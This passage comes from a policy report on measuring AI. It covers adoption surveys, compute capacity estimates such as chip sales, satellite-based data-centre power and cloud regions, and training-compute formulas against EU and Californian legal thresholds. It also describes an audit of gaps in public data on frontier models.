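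Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes to the old question peaked at around 14 per cent in July 2025 and then fell to about 12 per cent, which some readers took as a sign of weak demand. On the broader question, the share of these firms answering yes rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October. Because the two series do not overlap, they cannot show on their own whether large firms paused and then resumed adopting AI or the old question missed the kinds of use that were growing.

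The latest change to the survey's wording came from an executive order, White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the President signed on 29 September 2026. The text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. It defines the new term as covering the same technologies. Willison was correct in November that the order had affected the survey. The Bureau's description of the survey, which he quotes, gives the order as the reason for new wording from 19 October. The question adds that the technology was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI", and its examples differ from those of November 2025.

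In the first results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. AI users fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent of all firms, but rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent when the "do not know" answers are excluded. As IBTimes UK stresses, nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Consecutive rounds also go to different businesses, so comparing each group's answers with its own from twelve weeks earlier would give better evidence. More changes may follow, since Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that in September the Bureau was already proposing revisions on AI's economic effects.

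### Why adoption comes first

These programmes focus more on AI adoption and economic effects than on frontier development, though data-centre investment and the OECD's work on computing and incidents are partial exceptions. The next planned American addition is also about adoption. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* describes a module, due to start in January 2027, that will link people's use of AI to a diary of their day. Regulators and government institutes that test AI models have a different job, so the pattern may not hold for them.

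The agencies state some of their reasons, and others can be inferred from how they work. One reason is their mandate. The ONS wants to know what AI contributes to the UK economy, and the OECD's index follows a recommendation addressed to governments. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) describes its purpose as a two-week snapshot of economic activity. None of these tasks requires knowing how many operations a training run used.

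Agencies can also measure AI adoption cheaply by adding a question to a form that businesses in their existing samples already receive. These samples are nearly useless for measuring frontier development, because six developers would make up only 0.0005 per cent of a sample of 1.2 million businesses and their answers would barely affect the average.

Even adding questions to a survey takes respondents' time and can require testing. The form with extra AI questions took about 20 minutes to complete. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, a request to the federal budget office, shows that approval depended on cognitive testing, in which trial respondents explain how they understand each question. Brookings' *Counting AI* warns that the burden on respondents limits what the survey can cover, and that the survey was never designed to measure how intensively firms use AI.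 The article proposes that AI providers report how much text and other output their models process, by industry and region. An index based on these reports would draw on frontier developers' own records, but it would still measure the use of finished models.

Comparability between countries is a further reason to stay with shared definitions, and even adoption figures are not yet comparable. The UK government's *AI adoption plan digital and technologies* reports that 25 per cent of British firms used at least one AI technology in December 2025. The American figure is 18 per cent, but this does not show that British firms were ahead, because the questions and samples differ. The American figure also rises to 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per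 cent of firms used AI. Statisticians have some reason to hesitate over measures that no country has tried, since they struggle to align even a yes-or-no question.

Agencies also have limited capacity for new work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a future ready evidence base in the UK* describes the ONS as focused on restoring the reliability of its core statistics, and raises the concern that this focus will leave the ONS unprepared for AI.

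## Measuring compute capacity

Compute capacity is the stock of AI chips and the power to run them, whatever the chips are used for. It is easier to observe from outside than most things about frontier AI. A data centre that can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses is visible from space, and a listed company that sells chips must publish its revenue. It is harder to turn this evidence into a figure that is comparable across countries and quarters.

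### The OECD's blueprint

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) was written to help governments measure and plan their AI compute. An expert group, co-chaired by people from Anthropic, the chip maker Nvidia and the British government, began by asking how much compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. How much a country needs depends on its aims, since training the largest models takes a few very large systems and teaching students takes many small ones. A national plan should then consider capacity (the availability and use of compute), effectiveness (skills, policy, innovation and access) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability).

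The group found no single unit that covers all AI compute. Systems combine chips, memory, networks and software in many ways, and the same machine can train AI models and run other work, such as weather simulations. The blueprint cites a study by Google in which machine learning accounted for less than 15 per cent of the company's energy use between 2019 and 2021, so a total for all its data centres would have been a poor measure of its AI compute.

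A country's measured share of compute capacity can depend heavily on whether we count machines or add up their speed. In November 2022, China had 32 per cent of the machines on a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and the United States had 25 per cent. Measured by the machines' combined speed, the United States had 44 per cent and China 11 per cent. Entry to the list is voluntary, so both comparisons leave out machines whose owners did not submit them.

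Owners did not always know their own capacity either. Of the 118 organisations and individuals who completed the group's survey in 2022, 27 per cent said they measured their AI compute, and 31 per cent had no metrics or tools for doing so.

### Six candidate measures

Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open databases on AI. It usually measures a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip widely used in 2023 and 2024) that would have the same theoretical number of operations per second. The table compares the main measures. Its last column sorts them into the three working classes for readiness. "Ready" here includes regular outside estimates that no statistical office has adopted.

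| Measure | Unit | Source | Lag | Main error | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Chip makers' accounts, reported prices | A quarter or so, and longer until the chips run | Price per chip | Ready, as a world estimate |
| Chips installed, by country | H100-equivalents | Operators' inventories | Depends on the collector | Operators that don't report | Defined but not collected |
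| Cluster size | Chips able to work on one job | Announcements, satellite images | Weeks to months | Where one cluster ends | Needs conceptual work |
| Data-centre power | Megawatts | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Weeks to months | Sites not found, cooling misread | Ready, with roughly half the world covered |
| Energy used by AI | Megawatt-hours | Meters and bills | A month to a year | Other work at the same site | Defined but not collected |
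| Cloud regions offering AI chips | Regions or zones | Cloud providers' public listings | Time since the last query | Number of chips unknown | Ready |

### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's own measure counts cloud regions, which are areas where a provider such as Amazon or Google runs data centres and sells computing to the public. Lehdonvirta and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). The researcher lists each provider's regions from its public website, records which AI chips customers can rent in each, and adds up the regions by country.

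The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* summarises a 2023 pilot that found 187 cloud regions belonging to six providers in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other members, more than half of the total, had no public cloud compute for AI. The full method covers nine providers that account for over 70 per cent of the world's spending on public cloud services.

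The OECD has since automated the collection. Its software queries seven providers and collects data by availability zone. These zones are smaller than regions and may contain one or more data centres. The software sorts chips into four tiers: those that can train models, those that can only adapt and run them, those that can only run them, and those of no use for AI. Each zone takes the tier of its best chip.

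Counting cloud zones by the tier of AI chip they offer is cheap and easy to repeat, and two analysts who query the same providers on the same day should get the same result. But providers don't disclose how many chips a zone contains. The top tier includes both Nvidia's A100, which first shipped in 2020, and its B300 from 2025, so a zone with a few hundred A100s counts as much as one with 100,000 B300s. The share of zones in each tier can also mislead. If two of a country's four zones are in the top tier and a provider opens a fifth zone for ordinary business software, the top-tier share falls from 50 to 40 per cent even though the country's AI chips haven't changed.

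For frontier AI, the larger omission is clusters that nobody rents out to the public. The American count leaves out Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, one of the largest data centres in the world, because its owner, SpaceXAI, is not among the seven providers. State-funded supercomputers are missing as well. The OECD chose public cloud partly because small firms and universities can use it, which makes sense for measuring who has access to AI chips. But public cloud data cannot show where developers could train the largest models. The OECD plans to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity.

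### Chips sold and clusters built

Sales give the best estimate of how much compute exists worldwide. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the computing hardware revenue that the company reports each quarter. Epoch splits this revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated average price to estimate how many were sold. For example, if Nvidia earned $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it sold a million of them.

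Prices are the weakest part of the estimates, because large customers negotiate in private and some buy whole servers. Nvidia has published totals that allow a check. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 15 per cent error for Blackwell is tolerable for forecasting, but Nvidia is the chipmaker with the best data. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most estimates a 90 per cent interval whose upper bound is about twice its lower bound.

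In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch counts chips on delivery, so some in that total may still be in warehouses. It also does not subtract retired chips, which matters little while most of the stock is only a year or two old but will matter more if growth slows.

Cluster size shows whether anyone has enough chips in one place for a very large training run, which a world total doesn't. Epoch AI has compiled data on more than 500 large AI systems built between 2019 and 2025, but it is hard to decide where a cluster ends. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. An engineer who wanted to know which chips could work on the same job might count two clusters at such a site, or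 might count two sites 50 kilometres apart as one if the link between them was fast enough. A definition needs a minimum network speed and a rule for chips that an operator splits among several customers. The later discussion of getting data from firms covers the American proposal for compulsory cluster reporting.

Any measure of the largest sites also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a figure is too low by a factor of about 1.4 after three and a half months.

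### Estimating power from satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a three-step method for individual data centres. Researchers first find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images. They then collect evidence on it, including building permits and permits for backup diesel generators. Finally, they estimate its IT power, which is the power its computing equipment can draw.

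The estimate often depends on cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much equipment can run. Researchers identify the type of cooling from high-resolution images, count the units and fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. The formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

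The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

When Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it estimates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other equipment. Epoch trusts this method more but can use it less often. To estimate the whole facility's power, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for the site.

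Epoch reports that about 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 megawatts, that means between 357 and 700 megawatts. The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of reference figures from other evidence, but Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this is not an independent test. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model can't estimate the power of some Amazon buildings because they have no visible cooling equipment.

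Outsiders can check much of this because the formulas and many of the sources are public. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies but does not publish it.

Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy for anyone who wants to know total capacity. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, and small sites are hard to find anywhere. A ministry can't rely on the list to compare its country with its neighbours, though a regulator interested in the ten largest sites probably can.

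### Energy used

Power is the rate of energy use, so a site with 946 megawatts of IT power could use at most 681 gigawatt-hours of energy in a 30-day month. Epoch estimates that idle time and maintenance reduce average consumption to 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, which would be 409 to 545 gigawatt-hours. Electricity companies bill from precise energy readings, so the definition and the records already exist.

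Data centre energy records are of limited use for measuring AI compute because a yearly figure for a whole site does not separate AI from other computing, such as storing a bank's records or a film library, unless the building contains only AI chips. In the EU, the Energy Efficiency Directive as revised in 2023 introduced yearly reporting for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has estimated the national electricity use of data centres by modelling the equipment in use.

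Some sites also make their own electricity. Cleanview, which tracks data centres and energy projects, reports that the Colossus 2 data centre takes no power from a utility. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. A survey of Tennessee's utilities would miss one of the world's largest users of AI chips, so an energy measure needs data from data-centre operators as well as utilities.

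### From 946 megawatts to operations per month

Forecasters and regulators often want to know how much computation a site could perform. Colossus 2 is a good example because the company has disclosed some of the inputs. Epoch's estimate of Colossus 2's IT power was 946 megawatts from the summer until November 2026, and a later edition of Epoch's list gives 1,246 megawatts.

The power per chip comes from the document that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, which Epoch quotes. The first group of chips at the site consisted of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s drawing about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts each with their share of the server. Multiplying by Epoch's 1.14 for other equipment gives 2.18 kilowatts. The number of chips is then

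946,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.18 kilowatts ≈ 435,000.

Epoch rates the speed of that first group at 278,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.53 per chip. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that Epoch believes most frontier training now uses. Each chip at Colossus 2 can therefore perform about 5.0 × 10^15 of these operations per second.

Utilisation is the share of that maximum speed that the chips achieve on average, including time when they stand idle. No published figure exists for this site, so the calculation assumes 40 per cent, as in the invented example of Alder. A month of 30 days has 2.59 million seconds, and the result is

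435,000 × 5.0 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP per month.

Since the formula only multiplies and divides, a 10 per cent change in utilisation, speed or IT power changes the result by 10 per cent. The uncertainty in the result therefore depends on how far each input could plausibly be from its assumed value.

| Input | Assumed | Plausible range | Result (10^27 FLOP per month) | Highest ÷ lowest |
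|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW (Epoch's factor of 1.4) | 1.6–3.2 | 2.0 |
| Power per chip | 2.18 kW | 2.07–2.28 kW (the site's other groups of chips) | 2.2–2.4 | 1.1 |
| Speed per chip | 5.0 × 10^15 | 2.5–5.0 × 10^15 (16-bit or 8-bit numbers) | 1.1–2.3 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 20–60% (assumed) | 1.1–3.4 | 3.0 |

Over these ranges, utilisation affects the result most, and it is the input that outsiders can't observe. But the ranking depends on the assumed range. If utilisation were certain to lie between 30 and 50 per cent, it would matter less than IT power or number format. The result is 0.4 × 10^27 with all four inputs at their worst and 5.0 × 10^27 with all four at their best, though either combination is unlikely.

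The range for IT power is probably too wide for this particular site. The company's filing lists 210, 220 and just over 400 megawatts for three groups of chips, and multiplying their sum by 1.14 gives 946. Epoch's figure therefore appears to be the company's own with an allowance added, so dividing it by the power per chip largely reproduces the filing's count of roughly 440,000 chips. The independent evidence comes from the cooling equipment, which Epoch thinks could support about 850 megawatts, and the power supply, which could support about 900. Both are within about 10 per cent of the company's figure. Cleanview gives a higher count of roughly 550,000 chips, which would raise the monthly total to 2.9 × 10^27.

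At most sites, nobody has disclosed which chips are installed, and their type can then matter more to the capacity estimate than anything in the table except utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that in November Epoch changed its view of which chips were at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, and cut the site's estimated capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its power estimate hardly changed, falling from 199 to 197 megawatts.

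### What capacity can't show

A data center's capacity sets an upper limit on training, but finding out how much computation went into a given model takes different records. At 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP per month, Colossus 2 could have trained more than six models the size of Alder in 30 days, but it may not have trained any. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a site can run many jobs at once or serve several customers, and Colossus 2 has at least three: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Some of its chips may spend the whole month answering users' questions.

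The limit can still help rule out sites. At the assumed utilisation, Colossus 2 would need about 32 hours to reach a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A site with a hundredth of its capacity would need over four months, and one with a thousandth would need more than three and a half years. A regulator looking for sites where a single developer might cross the threshold could reasonably ignore the smallest ones, provided that developers don't combine many of them.

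### Location, owner and user

Counting compute by country is arguably the wrong approach, because developers rent compute across borders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A country could host a huge data centre but have no frontier developers, and a developer could train its models entirely on chips abroad. The OECD's blueprint left governments to decide whether compute counts as domestic if it is foreign-owned or located abroad.

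Some decisions depend on where the chips are. A grid planner has to supply power to that location, whoever rents the chips. The OECD notes that a government can enforce its rules on equipment within its borders, and that nearby data centres respond faster to users. A forecaster asking which company might train the next leading model needs to know who uses the chips, while an official studying market power may care most about who owns them.

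The practical answer is to record all three for each site. Otherwise, if Britain counted compute by location and the United States by user, chips in Britain that an American developer rented would appear in both totals. With all three recorded, a statistician can total the chips by any one field without counting any twice.

The user is the hardest of the three to establish. Epoch has estimated how much compute five developers were using in December 2025. For SpaceXAI, which runs its own data centres, the top of the 90 per cent interval is 1.3 times the bottom. For Google DeepMind it is 2.5 times, because outsiders don't know how much of Google's enormous stock of chips goes to DeepMind, to cloud customers or to other Google products. The cloud companies' rental contracts and internal allocation records could show this, but satellite images can't.

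## Measuring training runs

Once a developer has the chips, the measure used most in laws and forecasts is each model's training compute. In an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate it, one starting from the model's design and the other from the chips.

### Two formulas, one model

Take an invented model called Birch, which is smaller than Alder. Birch has 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The formula based on the model's design is

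training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

so Birch takes 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of several studies that outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. When a model processes a token to predict the next one, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

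The formula should include only active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the model. If each token used a tenth of Birch's parameters, the training compute would be 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate it by a factor of ten.

The hardware formula is the one used earlier for Alder and for the Colossus 2 data centre:

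training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Birch's developer uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, runs them at an average of 40 per cent of that speed, and trains for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. The training run therefore uses about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of chips and the duration come from the developer's logs. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and, as at Colossus 2, depends on the number format. The European Commission counts operations in all formats equally, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. Utilisation usually lies between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips wait for data and for earlier calculations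 to finish.

The hardware estimate for Birch is 8 per cent higher than the estimate from the short formula. Assuming a utilisation of 37 per cent would have made them equal, so rounding alone could explain the gap. The two methods also count different calculations. The short formula leaves out most of the computation a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller one. Chip records include calculations that the developer repeats to save memory, which the Commission lets developers leave out.

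Among 23 models whose developers disclosed enough information to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and take their geometric mean, which for Birch is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission instead lets developers choose any method, as long as they document it and believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent.

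Asking for both estimates is a useful check only if their inputs are independent. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens processed per second, divided by the maximum the chips could process per second for that model. A developer who measures utilisation this way has already used the parameter and token counts, so the hardware formula is just the other formula rearranged, and the two results will agree even if the token count is wrong. A regulator would do better to get the number of chips and their running times from the company that rents them out.

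### What counts as training

Both formulas require someone to decide which computation to include. This choice used to matter little because pre-training took nearly all the computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama 3's later training, which used worked examples, took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, they cite an estimate of about 20 per cent for post-training.

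The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before the model goes into use. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Case | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counted under the general rule | Counted, including the model's own attempts |
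| Synthetic data | Counted unless the data are public | Left out if other models could use the same data |
| Distillation | Training of the parent model left out | Parent's training left out, its work during the new model's training counted |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out |
| Merged models | Compute of all the parts counted | All distinct compute for a merger, only the largest part for some other combinations |
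| Answering users | Left out | Left out |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Suppose Birch generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while training on the selected trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24. An analyst who put only the selected tokens into the formula would miss more than three quarters of the compute used in this stage. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used about 540 times as much compute to choose each move as to learn from it.

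Synthetic data are training data that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100. It exempts publicly available synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell them apart from other public data. In principle, a company could lower its compute total by publishing the data before training on them. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data altogether, partly because auditors would struggle to tell who or what had written them. However, they acknowledge that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

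Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Suppose Birch generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer uses them to train a 20-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the data takes 2 × 10^24. The total, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, is about a twentieth of the compute needed to train Birch, although the small model may have acquired many of Birch's abilities. New York's frontier AI law originally covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

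The two approaches differ most on combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission adds up the parts, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest part, 10^25, because they expect the combined model to draw on abilities its parts already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but say they have seen no evidence that this will become common.

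Leaving out failed experiments makes sense when the total is meant to indicate what one model can do, because only the researchers learned from them. A forecaster estimating the resources needed to reach the frontier should include them, since a competitor would also have some failures. Some cases fall in between. If a fault destroys a day's progress and the developer repeats that day from a saved copy, the lost work contributed nothing to the model, but the hardware formula will include it unless someone subtracts it.

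Both definitions exclude the compute used to answer prompts. Birch needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token reply takes about 2 × 10^14. If Birch first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times higher and the answer may be much better, but Birch's training compute is the same.

### The legal thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover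 or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition is much shorter than the Commission's annex and leaves more for developers and their lawyers to interpret.

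The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium on AI safety, published a brief on measuring training compute in 2024. Erben and colleagues say their analysis is consistent with many of the brief's recommendations, but they disagree with it on matters such as fixed reporting timelines. This broad agreement is encouraging for the basic formulas, but it does not settle how the industry would count synthetic data or combined models.

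Both estimates put Birch above the EU threshold and below the Californian one, so the choice of formula doesn't matter for this model. It could matter for a model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 30 per cent margin, the true figure could be between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody could be sure whether the model was over the EU threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Erben and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the training compute of notable models between 2018 and 2024, which amounts to a tenfold increase every 17 to 20 months. When the US government first used a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. It also quotes Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations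 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

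Outsiders can only roughly count the models near a threshold. The EU uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. The true number could have been more than 60 per cent higher than the confirmed one.

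### Costa's audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how much outsiders know about the leading models. Costa tried to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, found that the public data could not support the analysis, and audited the data instead. He selected 62 AI systems and recorded what was publicly known about each by 12 August 2026. The compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI.

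For capability, Costa looked mainly at time horizons from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The audit separates closed systems, which people can use only through the developer or its partners, from open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Systems | Selected | Training compute known | Time horizon known | Both known |
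|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Compute figures exist for 69 per cent of the systems but are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Only seven systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon, so any estimate of how time horizons rise with training compute has to rely on those seven. They come from a limited period and weren't chosen to represent different developers.

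Costa found a second problem in the time horizons themselves. METR has revised its test, and seven systems have results from both versions 1.0 and 1.1. Costa plotted the new results against the old ones on a logarithmic scale. If the revision had multiplied every result by the same factor, the slope would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a time horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of the change in the test for faster progress.

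The evidence for the changed scale is weak. The interval for the slope only just excludes 1, and it is based on seven systems. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old results as exact, which they aren't.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected the 62 systems for his intended analysis and lists four known systems that he left out. A different selection would give different percentages, so "19 of 27" doesn't establish the share of all closed models that lack a compute figure. The selection is less likely to account for the overall pattern, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters usually gives outsiders most of what they need for the first formula, while a closed developer can withhold all of it.

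### How selective disclosure distorts a trend

Suppose one closed and one open model come out every year. The closed model always uses ten times as much training compute as the open one, and both amounts grow fourfold each year.

| Year | Closed model (FLOP) | Open model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

In 2024, both developers publish their figures, and the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10^25. By 2026, the closed developer has stopped publishing, which leaves only the other developer's figure of 1.6 × 10^26. Based on the published figures, compute appears to have grown fivefold in two years, or about 2.2 times a year, when it actually grew four times a year.

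If half the figures had gone missing at random, the estimate would have been less precise but correct on average. Here, a larger sample with the same gaps would give the same wrong growth rate with a narrower margin of error. An analyst can avoid the mistake by treating open and closed models separately, but then has no estimate for closed models in 2026, the ones a regulator cares about most.

The bias can also go the other way. A developer may publish a model's compute figure because it is impressively low, while rivals keep quiet about models that used a lot of compute and performed poorly. The published figures would then overstate how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Costa argues that analysts can't treat the missing figures as random, since disclosure depends on the type of access, the developer's practice and the date.

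### Recording compute and capability for the same models

The remedy is to collect both training compute and test results for each model. A useful record would list the compute for each stage of training, the number format and the estimation method. For the test results, it would include the version of each test and how much compute the model could use to answer. Keeping the training stages separate would let a statistician calculate total compute under European or Californian rules from the same record, and recalculate old totals when the rules change.

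A regulator could fill the gap by obtaining compute figures for closed models in confidence, an option covered in the later discussion of getting data from a handful of firms. Alternatively, METR or someone else could test the open-weight models, whose compute is already known. In Costa's sample, that would raise the number of systems with both a compute figure and a test result from seven to as many as 42, without any new disclosure by developers. Open-weight models can't substitute for closed frontier models, but testers can run them again years later, which makes them good reference points for comparing versions of a test. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 per cent departure from a slope of 1 between the two versions of METR's test would take about 31 systems measured on both.

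### Readiness of five measures

The table uses the three working classes introduced earlier, and the classifications are not Costa's or the Commission's.

| Measure | Unit | Class | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | FLOP per model | Defined but not collected | Figures for most closed models |
| Total development compute | FLOP per model or firm | Needs conceptual work | How to divide shared experiments among models |
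| Runs above a threshold | Number per year | Defined but not collected | A regular count that includes closed models |
| Training data volume | Tokens | Needs conceptual work | Tokens differ between developers |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | Needs conceptual work | Where to draw the boundary |

Pre-training compute is the measure closest to being ready. For open-weight models it arguably already is, since Epoch AI regularly publishes estimates. The disputes over distillation and synthetic data mostly concern other stages of training, so a developer could report pre-training compute now and add compute from those stages when the rules are clearer.

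Total development compute includes the experiments that the legal definitions leave out. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP on research that helps it build Birch and three later models, there is no agreed way to divide that amount among the four models. A total per firm per year avoids this problem but gives less information about any one model.

The EU rules provide a method, with a margin of error, for estimating whether training compute exceeds a threshold. But they apply to models rather than runs, and a model may combine several runs, while an abandoned run may produce no model. The simplest option is to count models above 10^25 FLOP and above 10^26 FLOP separately, using the Commission's method for both. The notifications that developers must send to the Commission could supply much of the data.

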